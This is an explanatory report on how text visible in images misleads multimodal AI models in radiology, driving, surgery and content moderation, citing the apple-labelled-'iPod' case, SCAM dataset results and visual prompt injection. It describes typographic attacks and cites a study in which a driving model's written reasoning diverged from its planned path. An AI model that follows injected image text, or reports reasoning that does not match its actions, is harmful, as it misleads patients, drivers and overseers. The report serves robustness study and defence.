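# Text in images as a source of error when multimodal AI is used in medicine, navigation and content moderation

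## What typographic errors are and what makes a use safety-critical

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, most often images or video together with text. People use such models to describe photographs, draft reports on X-rays or check whether a picture breaks a website's rules. Text in a picture, such as a shop sign, a scanner's label or a handwritten note, can affect the model's output just as the objects in the picture can. This is mostly useful, since a model that could not read road signs would be worse at helping people navigate. But the text can be false or irrelevant, and a model may rely on it even when the rest of the picture contradicts it. A typographic error is a wrong output caused by text visible in the image, regardless of who put the text there or why.

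The mechanism is easiest to follow in an older and simpler system, OpenAI's CLIP.

### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released CLIP in January 2021. It consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list amounts to a direction in a space of many dimensions, and CLIP's score for a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

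score = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

Here v is the picture's list of numbers and t is the caption's. A score near 1 means the two point in nearly the same direction, so CLIP rates the caption as a good match for the picture.

The fit comes from training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text and fed the networks 32,768 pairs at a time. Training adjusted both networks to raise the scores of the true pairs in each batch and lower the scores of every other pairing of image and caption. Each image was therefore scored against its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

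To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and takes the caption with the highest score for the image. "None of these" is a possible result only if someone writes a caption for it.

CLIP learned to read text in images as a by-product of learning to match web images with their captions. A photo of a bakery with BAKERY over the door probably has the word "bakery" in its caption, so recognising the letters is an easy way to find the right caption. Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of text in an image into machine-readable characters, among the tasks that CLIP learned to perform during training.

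### From a picture to a written answer

Unlike CLIP, which only outputs scores, a vision-language model generates sentences. Most of these models share a design that *BtsPruner* (2026) divides into three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The vision encoder does the same job as CLIP's image encoder, but it outputs many lists of numbers, one for each region of the picture. The projector converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then generates its answer piece by piece from the converted lists and the user's question.

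According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 remain. Each of the 256 becomes a visual token. (A token is the unit in which a language model takes in text, roughly a word or part of one.) LLaVA, an early open model that its developers described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), was simpler. It took its vision encoder directly from CLIP and used a single matrix as the projector.

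What matters for typographic errors is the last step. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the language model's input as one stream of tokens, some from the image and some from typed text. Medical systems can work the same way: *CWCD* (2026) sets out a pipeline in which the visual tokens of a chest X-ray go in together with the text tokens, and a findings report comes out. Nothing in this layout marks a patch with handwriting on it as less reliable than a patch that shows a lung. Nor does it wall off words in the picture from words in the question. If a model keeps these things apart, it does so because training taught it to, and training may have taught it imperfectly. (The companies behind the large commercial models have not published their architectures, so for those this is a reasonable guess.)

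### The apple and the iPod

The classic example comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021), which reported that some artificial neurons in CLIP's image encoder responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". If a thing and its name activate the same neuron, later stages of the computation have trouble telling which one was in the picture.

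The researchers tested this by sticking wrong labels on everyday objects. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the result that became famous, in which CLIP recognised an apple correctly but classified the same kind of apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten paper label reading "iPod". Adding text to a photo digitally also worked. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP's top guess for a photo of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With the word "pizza" pasted over the photo eight times, "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. A string of dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, even though the text did not name that object.

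The error was partly caused by the choice of captions. "Apple" and "iPod" are both partial descriptions of an apple with "iPod" written on it, and people who tried better-worded captions found the error much less common. This is less reassuring in a hospital or on a road than in a demonstration, because nobody there knows beforehand which words will appear.

The model in the apple example is more than five years old, so the example shows what kind of mistake is possible but not how often a 2026 model makes it. Researchers still study the mechanism. *Dyslexify*, a 2026 paper on defending CLIP, traces the effect to particular components in the later layers of the vision encoder, which pick up written text and pass it into the model's summary of the whole image.

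### What counts as a typographic error

The word "causes" in the definition needs care, because a sticker can also cause an error by covering the part of the picture that matters. To show that the words caused the error, a tester has to compare the labelled apple with the same apple under a blank label, or put the text where it hides nothing. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, adding white strips above and below each photo and writing the text there.

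In this report, a typographic error occurs when a model correctly reads text in an image but gives it too much weight. The text is usually spelled correctly. In everyday English the term means a spelling mistake, which is a different problem. A doctor who types "pnuemonia" into the question box may get a worse answer, but the misspelling is in the typed question rather than the image.

Typographic attacks differ from invisible pixel changes, in which an attacker uses software to compute alterations to an image that are too small for a person to notice but push a model towards a wrong answer. Text in an image is visible to anyone, and OpenAI remarked that the attack "requires no more technology than pen and paper". Goh and colleagues judged it weaker than related attacks because it works only on models with neurons that respond to both words and things, but stronger because the attacker, who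 they noted could be a six-year-old, needs no program and no access to the model's internals.

Typographic errors differ in whether the model takes the text as a description or an instruction. Suppose a video frame from an operation shows a vessel that is plainly bleeding. If the words "no bleeding" appear on the frame, they act as a false label because they contradict what the frame shows. The word "proceed" on the same frame describes nothing, but it can cause harm if the model follows it as an instruction instead of doing what the surgeon asked. Researchers call text that a model follows in this way a visual prompt injection. A CLIP-type model can be misled by the false label but can't follow the instruction, because it only outputs a score. A vision-language model is vulnerable to both, and a false instruction can have a greater effect when the model has more freedom to act on its answers.

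False labels and false instructions are not always easy to tell apart. "No left turn" on a scrap of paper is a false label if a model concludes that the junction has a turning ban, and a false instruction if the model just drives straight on. In navigation, a vehicle cannot solve the problem by ignoring all text, because it is supposed to obey some of the text it sees.

A typographic attack is text that someone placed on purpose to cause an error. Incidental text is there for ordinary reasons, such as the side marker on an X-ray, a shop's name or a caption across a meme. A model may make the same mistake in either case, but the likelihood of the mistake depends on different things. For an attack, it depends on whether someone would gain from the error and can get text in front of the camera or into the file. For incidental text, it depends on how often such text appears in the setting. Some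 settings have it in nearly every image, though most of it will be true or harmless. A defence that looks for suspicious text may not catch a genuine label left over from the previous patient.

### When a use is safety-critical

A use is safety-critical if a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious loss of rights before someone corrects it. This depends on how the model is used. The same mistake by the same model could file an apple under "electronics" in a holiday album or lead a surgical team to believe that a bleeding vessel is dry. Uses within a sector also differ. If a hospital uses a vision-language model to sort pictures for its newsletter, a stray word in one of them is unlikely to cause serious harm.

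Whether a use is safety-critical depends largely on whether someone can correct an error before it causes harm. A radiologist who reads a machine-drafted report alongside the X-ray has a chance to catch a false sentence, while the passenger in a car that has misread a sign may have only a second or two. Even with enough time, a reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen corrects nothing, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgement or other evidence, a habit known as automation bias. A use with a human check is therefore still safety-critical unless the check reliably catches errors in time, which should be measured rather than assumed because the operating manual requires a check.

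"Serious loss of rights" covers cases without physical injury. A moderation model, which labels posts or images as allowed or not allowed under a policy, can wrongly flag a family photo and lead to a person losing their account or livelihood, or to a police visit. It can also miss a threat, in which case the harm may be physical. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of photographed typographic attacks, names medical decision support, navigation and content moderation as settings at risk.

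### Measuring the effect

Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 images right when they carry no misleading text, and 58 right when they do. The accuracy drop is 98 − 58 = 40 percentage points. One can also say that the model lost 40 of its 98 right answers, or 41%. Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. Points tell a hospital how many more images in every hundred will go wrong. The share tells a researcher how much of the model's ability the text wiped out. (Strictly it is a net share: if the text happened to turn two wrong answers into right ones, the model lost 42 of the original 98.)

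For a model that starts at 98, the two numbers are so close that confusing them matters little, but they differ more for weaker models. Qraitem and colleagues tested four vision-language models from 2023 on photos of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food, using false captions written by GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time. Two of their results appear below the worked example, and the last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

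| | Right without text | Right with text | Accuracy drop | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 98% | 58% | 40 points | 41% |
| GPT-4V (Qraitem and colleagues) | 72.7% | 31.8% | 40.9 points | 56% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (Qraitem and colleagues) | 50.8% | 9.9% | 40.9 points | 81% |

GPT-4V and LLaVA lose exactly the same number of percentage points. Qraitem and colleagues, however, report a loss of 41% for GPT-4V and 80% for LLaVA, and conclude that GPT-4V is much more robust. Their figure for GPT-4V is a drop in percentage points, while their figure for LLaVA is a share of its starting score. Measured as shares, the losses are 56% for GPT-4V and 81% for LLaVA, so GPT-4V is still more robust, but by a much smaller margin.

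A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. MiniGPT-4, the weakest model in the same test, fell only from 27.7% to 22.4%. The researchers suspect that the attack affected it less because it read text poorly. It was wrong on nearly three in four images even before the attack, so its small drop is not a good reason to use it in a clinic.

The other common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. In the worked example, the 100 images could be surgical frames that all show bleeding, each with "no bleeding" written on it. The model has to answer "bleeding" or "no bleeding". If it answers "no bleeding" for 42 of the frames, the attack success rate is 42%. But if it also gives that answer for 2 of the frames when they carry no text, its baseline error is 2%, and the text added 42 − 2 = 40 percentage points.

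A difference of two points hardly matters. But a poor model might miss the bleeding in 35 of the clean frames and 42 of the frames with text. Its attack success rate would also be 42%, even though the text added only 7 points. Without the baseline, the two models look equally easy to fool. They are equally bad for the patient, since each misses 42 bleeds when text is present, but they need different remedies. The good model needs protection from misleading text, while the poor one needs replacing, because it would still miss about a third of the bleeds if a filter removed every word from the picture.

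Goh and colleagues handled the baseline differently. In their automated test on 1,000 photos, an attack did not count as a success if CLIP had already given the photo the attacker's label without any text. Under this rule, adding the word "trash" made CLIP label the photo as a waste container in 95.4% of cases, and adding "meow" made it label the photo as a Siamese cat in 46.5%. Counting individual switches suits a classifier that always returns the same answer for the same image. Many vision-language models vary from one run to the next, so some of their answers would have switched without the added text, and a second run on the clean images shows how many.

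In the bleeding example, the accuracy drop and the corrected attack success rate are both 40 points because there are only two possible answers, so every wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. The two measures can differ when the model has more answers to choose from. For example, text meant to make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign may instead make it report a billboard. This counts as a failed attack, but it still lowers accuracy and the car still does not stop.

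## Where these models are used and what depends on their answers

Hospitals, carmakers and online platforms use software that interprets images, but much of it is older and narrower than a vision-language model. In this section, a use is "deployed" if people rely on it in ordinary life or work. It is "in trial" if it affects real patients or real traffic under a research protocol or a test operator, and "research only" if it runs on recordings, in simulation or in a laboratory. Trials can be large, and one in radiology has already covered almost 8 million examinations.

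### Medicine: what the FDA has authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of medical devices that use AI and that it has authorised for sale in the United States. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The FDA authorised 335 of them in 2025, and about three quarters of the listed devices are for radiology. The total is approximate because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and can miss those whose makers used other words.

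The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* does not show how many of the devices are vision-language models. On the list's web page, the agency encourages manufacturers to state in their public summaries whether a device has functions based on a large language model, so that a future update can identify those devices. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 1,016 authorisations, current to December 2024, that found no large language models. Most devices on the list do one narrow job, such as looking for a bleed on a head scan and raising an alert. Like CLIP, a classifier of that kind can be misled by a label in the image but can't follow a written instruction.

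Newer designs reached the market in 2026. In January and February, the FDA cleared two Aidoc devices that pick out urgent CT scans. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* quotes the public summaries, which call the system "foundation model-based". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In September, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported the clearance of another foundation-model tool, which detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and marks their locations. Neither description establishes that the product uses a vision-language model, since a foundation model need not handle language.

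According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced in June that it had clearance for what it describes as the first medical-device software with a language model that patients interact with directly. Unlike software that reads scans, its agents perform care-related tasks and connect to the patient's electronic record.

Authorisation allows a company to sell a device, but it doesn't show that hospitals use it or that patients do better. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 devices cleared up to December 2025. The researchers found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

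### AI-drafted radiology reports

Besides marking a spot on an X-ray, a vision-language model can draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. None of these drafting tools had FDA authorisation in June 2026, as Palmer reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (2026), but radiology practices were already using them in studies approved by research ethics boards. The "breakthrough designation" in her title gives a company closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but not permission to sell. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement, described a third company's drafting software as still for investigational use only.

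The largest published figures come from a trial at Radiology Partners, whose network reads more than 55 million imaging studies a year. Its subsidiary Mosaic Clinical Technologies issued *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* in November 2026. By 22 October, the unauthorised models had drafted reports for about 6.3 million X-ray and 1.7 million CT examinations. They were drafting more than 37,000 a day, equivalent to about a quarter of the roughly 150,000 studies the network reads daily.

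A radiologist can confirm, edit or reject each finding before signing. To judge the drafts, the company's researchers ran the models on 237,905 older examinations and had panels of radiologists review a sample without knowing whether a finding came from the model or from the original report. On chest X-rays, 91.2% of the drafts were free of errors, against 83.0% of the original reports. These are the company's own figures, and error rates on ordinary scans do not show what happens when a scan carries a misleading word. They do suggest that errors will be hard to catch, because a radiologist who finds about nine drafts in ten correct has little reason from daily experience to suspect the one that is wrong.

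Mosaic Clinical Technologies says efficiency rose by 31% on X-rays and more than 27% on CT among radiologists who had read at least 50 drafts. Reporting time fell by 49% in Harrison.ai's pilot study. Some of the time saved comes from less dictation, but some may come from spending less time looking at the image, and the averages don't distinguish between the two. Mosaic says it tracks how often radiologists change a draft and how long they take to sign, partly to catch over-reliance. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, raised the same worry with Palmer, asking whether radiologists might dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre drafts.

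The check also has to come before anyone acts. According to Hall (2026), Aidoc says a radiologist gives final approval to reports from its drafting tool, First Read. Yet Hartford HealthCare, a US hospital group, told Palmer in June that it planned to try First Read in emergency departments and intensive care units, where clinicians used to looking at X-rays would use it. If one of them treats a patient based on the draft, the radiologist's approval may come too late.

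These systems read a lot of text. Harrison.ai's software takes in the patient's clinical history and earlier reports along with the images, and Mosaic's models use the previous examination and clinical context. Some text is in the image itself. On an X-ray of a hand or knee, a small L or R may be the only sign of which side of the body it shows.

### Chatbots and surgical video

Patients and doctors can show a scan to a general chatbot without a hospital buying anything. In October 2024 Elon Musk publicly invited people to submit X-rays and MRI scans to Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. People already use the chatbot this way, although nobody has authorised it as a device for reading scans. A phone photo of a hospital screen also captures anything else on the screen, which can include another doctor's annotation or a previous diagnosis.

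The person checking the answer may have no medical training. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on the risks of generative AI in medical devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency thinks risk rises with how independently the software directs or takes action and how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. The agency is considering whether patient-facing software carries more risk because patients are less able to tell when an answer is unreliable. It also asks about tools that advise people whether to seek care, because both sending someone to hospital needlessly and keeping them away can be unsafe. According to its page, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance.

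Surgical assistance is at a much earlier stage. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that turn images and instructions into physical movements, and describes surgery as a use that researchers are still exploring. The AI that doctors already use on live video is narrower. Software that the FDA first authorised in 2021 draws a box around a suspected polyp during a colonoscopy, and the doctor decides what to do.

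### Cars, drones and phones

A car's control loop has to complete a cycle in roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, but a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer, according to Guo and Su (2026) in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second and 28 metres in two seconds. A model that slow can suggest a different route but can't be relied on for emergency braking.

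Guo and Su sort research systems by how much language processing remains while the car is driving. Some designs use a language model only in training, to teach a smaller network that then drives without it. Others keep the model's internal calculations but don't generate words, or call on the full model only in difficult scenes. One such system, DualDriveVLA, does so in about 15% of scenarios. The most demanding designs run the model on every camera frame. A car with no language model on board can't obey a written instruction in the way a chatbot might, though its network could have learned some of the larger model's tendency to rely on written words. Calling on the model only in difficult scenes reduces its exposure to misleading text, but perhaps by less than the 15% figure suggests, because a strange sign may be what makes a scene difficult.

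The companies' own descriptions fit different parts of this scheme:

- Waymo, which carries paying passengers in cars with no driver, said in December 2025 that its driving model pairs a fast component for sensor data with a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini. The vision-language model handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear road. This is the clearest case of deployment.
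- Tesla describes a single neural network that runs from camera images to driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said in October 2025 that the network can also explain itself in words. The driving system is deployed, but this description does not settle how far language affects the steering in a customer's car.
- Wayve, a British company, presented a model called LINGO-2 in 2024 that drove on public roads while commenting on its decisions. That was a trial.
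- Nvidia released its Alpamayo models in January 2026 mainly as teachers, from which carmakers can train smaller models to run in the vehicle.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 on recorded drives and in simulation. They corrupted the typed commands but not the camera images, so they did not test errors caused by text in images. Both models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, but changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. A safety driver could therefore read a sensible explanation on a screen while the car did something else.

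Drones that use a vision-language model to choose where to fly or land are mostly research systems, but phone assistants for blind people have been in daily use since 2023, when the app Be My Eyes began to offer descriptions generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. Much of their value is in reading text, for example to tell users what a letter says or which bus has just arrived. OpenAI noted that year that Be My Eyes warned its users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. The warning is sensible, but it covers some of the situations where users most need to know what is in front of them.

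### Content moderation

Platforms screen images with several methods, some of which do not read text. The standard method for known images of child sexual abuse is hash matching. Software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, developed in 2009, reduces an upload to a numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images already identified as abuse. The software does not interpret captions, although writing on a picture, like any other mark, can change the fingerprint. A newly made image has no fingerprint on file, so a classifier, a language model or a person has to judge what it shows.

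Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it would focus its automated scanning on severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and wait for user reports before acting on most lesser ones. It had also begun using large language models for a second opinion on some content before taking action. Because the policy automates fewer minor decisions, a larger share of the automated decisions now concern serious violations.

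AI developers screen the inputs and outputs of their own systems and supply moderation models to others. OpenAI's moderation model of September 2024, based on GPT-4o, scores images for violence, self-harm and sexual content. At launch, its category for sexual content involving minors covered text only. In the spring of 2025, Google released ShieldGemma 2 and Meta released Llama Guard 4, two moderation models that accept images and can be run by other developers. Whoever uses such a model decides what happens after a high score, such as blurring the picture, sending it for human review or closing the account.

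Human moderators still handle many of the appeals and the cases that depend on context, such as satire or news footage. Models also have to deal with context, and much of it is written, such as a caption that can turn a photograph of a school into a threat.

### What a wrong answer can cost

In the table below, a miss means the model overlooks a danger, and a false alarm means it reports one that isn't there. The table lists the worst plausible outcomes, and most errors will do far less harm.

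| Use and status | What the model decides | Text it must read | Who can stop a wrong answer, and how fast | Worst outcome of a miss | Worst outcome of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and triage on scans (deployed) | Which scan comes first, or where to look | Side markers, view labels | The radiologist, in minutes to hours | A patient with a brain bleed waits too long | A healthy patient's scan delays an urgent one |
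| Drafted radiology reports (in trial) | Which findings the draft contains | Side markers, earlier reports, clinical history | The radiologist before signing, usually in minutes | A collapsed lung or tumour goes untreated | A needless procedure |
| Chatbots shown scans (deployed) | Whether the finding looks serious | Screen labels, attached reports | A doctor, or an untrained user; perhaps nobody | Someone with an emergency stays at home | Needless or harmful treatment |
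| Surgical video assistance (research only) | What the tissue shows, or the next step | Instrument readings, screen overlays | The surgeon, in seconds | Bleeding continues unnoticed | An unnecessary and harmful intervention |
| Driving with a language model (deployed at Waymo) | Whether a scene calls for a stop or another route | Road signs, temporary notices | A driver if there is one, otherwise other onboard software, in a second or two | A fatal collision | Sudden braking and a crash from behind |
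| Drones (research only) | Where to fly or land | Signs, landing-site markings | A remote pilot, in seconds, if the link works | A crash into people | A forced landing in a bad place |
| Phone assistants for blind people (deployed) | What is ahead, or what a label says | Street signs, bus numbers, packaging | The user or a bystander, in seconds | A step into traffic, or the wrong medicine | The user turns back from a safe route and is stranded |
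| Screening of posts (deployed) | Whether a post stays up, and sometimes whether an account does | Captions, memes, screenshots of chats | Staff on appeal, in hours to months; for a miss, only someone who reports it | Abuse continues, or a threat is carried out | A police investigation of an innocent person |
| Screening of AI inputs and outputs (deployed) | Whether an AI tool answers or shows an image | Words in uploaded and generated images | Often nobody before the user sees the result | The tool produces abuse material or encourages self-harm | The tool refuses to help someone in danger |

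Driving leaves the least time to correct an error. Robotaxi companies have used software recalls to fix driving errors. A recall protects future passengers but comes too late for anyone in the car when the error happens. In content moderation, the urgency depends on the type of error, because a false alarm can be corrected on appeal but some missed violations need immediate action.

### Is moderation safety-critical?

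There is a decent argument that content moderation is not safety-critical. Most wrong decisions concern posts that nobody needed urgently, and a platform can restore a deleted photo, while surgeons and drivers cannot reverse their mistakes in this way. Li and colleagues make a related contrast between harmful text and unsafe physical actions, which no filter can correct once a robot has misused a surgical tool or a car has ignored a pedestrian. If every moderation mistake counted equally, the typical one would probably be the loss of a joke or holiday picture, and the term "safety-critical" would not fit.

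One platform may use the same model to enforce nudity rules and to detect suicide threats and child abuse, so its typical mistakes are a poor guide to its mistakes in the most serious cases. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's systems flagged the photos, and the company closed his account. The police investigated him and found that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, and he lost his phone number and years of emails and photos, The New York Times reported in 2022. The case shows how much harm a false alarm can do, but not how often text causes one, because text in the photos was not the issue. It also shows that a "reversible" decision may stay in place even when a company has the power to reverse it.

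Missed harmful content gets less attention than mistaken removals, partly because it produces fewer complaints. A user whose post disappears knows about it and has a reason to appeal, while a child in an undetected abuse image may not know that the image is online. If a model misses a post in which someone says they intend to kill themselves tonight, a review next week is too late, and the post gets an earlier review only if another user reports it.

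When a moderation model misses an abusive image, the effect depends on whether people have come to rely on the model. The same is true of a triage device that misses a brain bleed. Neither tool caused the problem it missed, and the image would have been online without the model. If a platform adds a model to its existing human review, a miss leaves users roughly where they were. If it cuts human review because the model now screens images first, a miss leaves users without a protection they used to have.

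Errors caused by text in images also weaken the argument that appeals can correct moderation mistakes. People copy memes, so the same words can appear on thousands of pictures. If those words mislead a model once, they may mislead it on many of the copies, and an appeals team staffed for scattered mistakes could fall far behind.

On balance, only some moderation is safety-critical. A model that enforces rules on spam or mild nudity is not safety-critical if the worst it can do is remove a post. Detecting new abuse material, threats and suicide posts is safety-critical, and so is any decision that can permanently close someone's account or send their name to the police, unless a person reliably checks it in time. The FDA's two axes, though meant for medical devices, separate these cases fairly well. A model that queues a suspicious family photo for trained staff has little independence. The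 same model has a great deal if it can close the account and file a report, even though it may have made the same mistake about the photo.

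## Laboratory tests of how often and why a written word outweighs the picture

The apple labelled "iPod" showed that a written word can override a picture, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers need many objects, many words and a second version of each photo with only the word removed. The SCAM dataset, which Westerhoff and colleagues published in a journal in March 2026, has all three.

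### How the SCAM test works

SCAM contains 1,162 photographs that nine people took with nine different phones in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it, for example a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. RTA-100, the largest earlier set of real photographs of this kind, has 1,000 images but only 100 kinds of object and 100 words. Some of the SCAM words matter on a road, including "pedestrian", "stop" and "no left turn".

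Each photo also has two edited copies. In one, the researchers painted over the handwriting in the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they typed the word back onto the note in a standard font, matching the colour of the original ink. The blank note is a control that separates the effect of the word from that of the paper. The typed copy tests whether text added by computer can stand in for a real label, since most earlier studies added text to existing images instead of photographing real labels.

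A CLIP-type model must choose between two captions for each photo, one naming the object and one naming the written word. The researchers averaged each caption over 32 wordings, such as "a bad photo of a clock", none of which describes an object with a word beside it. A vision-language model must answer the question "What entity is depicted in the image?" by choosing between the same two options, shown in random order.

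When there are only two options, as in the bleeding example, the accuracy drop also equals the attack success rate minus the baseline error rate. Guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scores below 50% follows the note more often than the picture.

### What makes a CLIP-type model easier to mislead

Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points when images contained handwritten words and by about 36 when the words were typed, probably because typed letters are easier to read than the handwriting, which came from nine people.

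Models varied widely around these averages. One of OpenAI's original CLIP encoders, ViT-L-14-336, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so the written word outweighed the object in about two photos out of three. Of the models that got at least 98% of the blank-note photos right, the most robust fell only from 98.4% to 91.8%. The average also includes some models that could barely read. In the full results from Westerhoff and colleagues, one small model scored 89.2% with blank notes and 90.8% with words on them. It was trained on only 128 million image-caption pairs, probably too few for it to learn to read. Among models that got more than 90% of the blank-note photos right, handwritten words caused or accompanied errors on about 31% of photos.

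Training data made a large difference. The researchers compared copies of one design, ViT-B-16, that the OpenCLIP project had trained on different collections of web images. A copy trained on the CommonPool collection got 88.7% of the handwritten photos right. A copy trained on the same number of examples, but only from the part of CommonPool that OpenAI's CLIP had selected, got 71.2%. The selection kept pictures that CLIP scored as a good match for their captions. A picture with its caption printed across it would score well, so the filter probably favoured pictures that a model could match to their captions by reading. OpenAI's own version of ViT-B-16 got 39.7%.

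Models that cut the image into smaller patches were also generally easier to mislead. With one set of training data, a model with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7% and its 16-pixel counterpart 69.2%. The coarser patches also did better with four of five other training sets. Smaller patches may make letters easier to distinguish, but that can't be the whole explanation, because higher image resolution should have the same effect. In SigLIP, a later family that learns from each image-caption pair separately, the 16-pixel model improved from 81.4% to 85.7% when its resolution rose. Coarse patches would be a poor remedy in a hospital anyway, because seeing a small fracture also takes fine detail.

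Accuracy fell sharply as the note covered more of the photo, but the size of the CLIP-type model had no noticeable effect. Legibility also matters when the text is an instruction. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) at Cisco gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL 4B images containing written harmful requests. Compliance depended on how legible the text was and differed widely between models.

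### Results for vision-language models

Westerhoff and colleagues tested twelve vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 with the two-choice question. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word | Accuracy drop, handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% | 58.6 points |
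| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% | 39.1 points |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% | 40.9 points |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 14.1 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% | 39.2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% | 47.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 15.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 27.9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 11.1 points |
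| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 14.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 8.2 points |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% | 2.7 points |

With blank notes, these models all score between 97% and 99.5%. A buyer who tested them only on clean photos could not tell that one would fail on more than half the photos once a word appeared, and another on about 3%. Even a small drop in accuracy meant several times as many errors. GPT-4o went from about 6 wrong photos to 37, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 8 to 103.

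Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can make up for a weak vision encoder. Their best evidence comes from the four LLaVA models, which all use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336. That encoder scored 33.9% on its own, but the 34B LLaVA model scored 84.9%. This may be because CLIP has to compress the whole scene into one list of numbers, while a language model receives the clock and the note as separate patches and can work out that "taxi" is only written on the note.

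But size doesn't explain everything in the table. Gemma 3 12B did worse than Gemma 3 4B, and the 90B Llama did worse than the 34B LLaVA. The LLaVA versions also use different language models (Yi in the 34B version, Vicuna in the 13B), so the improvement may come from better training as much as from more parameters.

The 34B LLaVA was more robust than a 7B version and also read better, scoring 69.3% against 63.8% on TextVQA, a test of questions about text in photos. Westerhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study by Kimura and colleagues (2024) found instead that better readers were more susceptible. Both results may be right, since Kimura and colleagues tested written instructions. A model that reads well may be better both at recognising that a label is irrelevant and at following a written instruction.

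The typed copies gave nearly the same overall accuracy as the handwritten originals, and the researchers conclude that synthetic text is a reliable stand-in. This is true for averages, but much less so for individual photos. The handwritten word misled an average vision-language model on 325 photos, and the typed version of the same word misled it on only 201 of those. The typed version also misled it on 96 photos where the handwriting had failed. A hospital could reasonably use typed labels to compare two models, but a model that resists a typed label may still be misled by the same word in handwriting.

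### The failed encoder swap

If the weakness comes from the encoder, a better encoder should reduce it. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this in LLaVA 1.5 7B by replacing OpenAI's encoder with CLIPA, which has a similar architecture but different training. On its own, CLIPA lost only 25 points on SCAM, compared with 65 for OpenAI's encoder. The researchers then trained the new combination using LLaVA's usual procedure.

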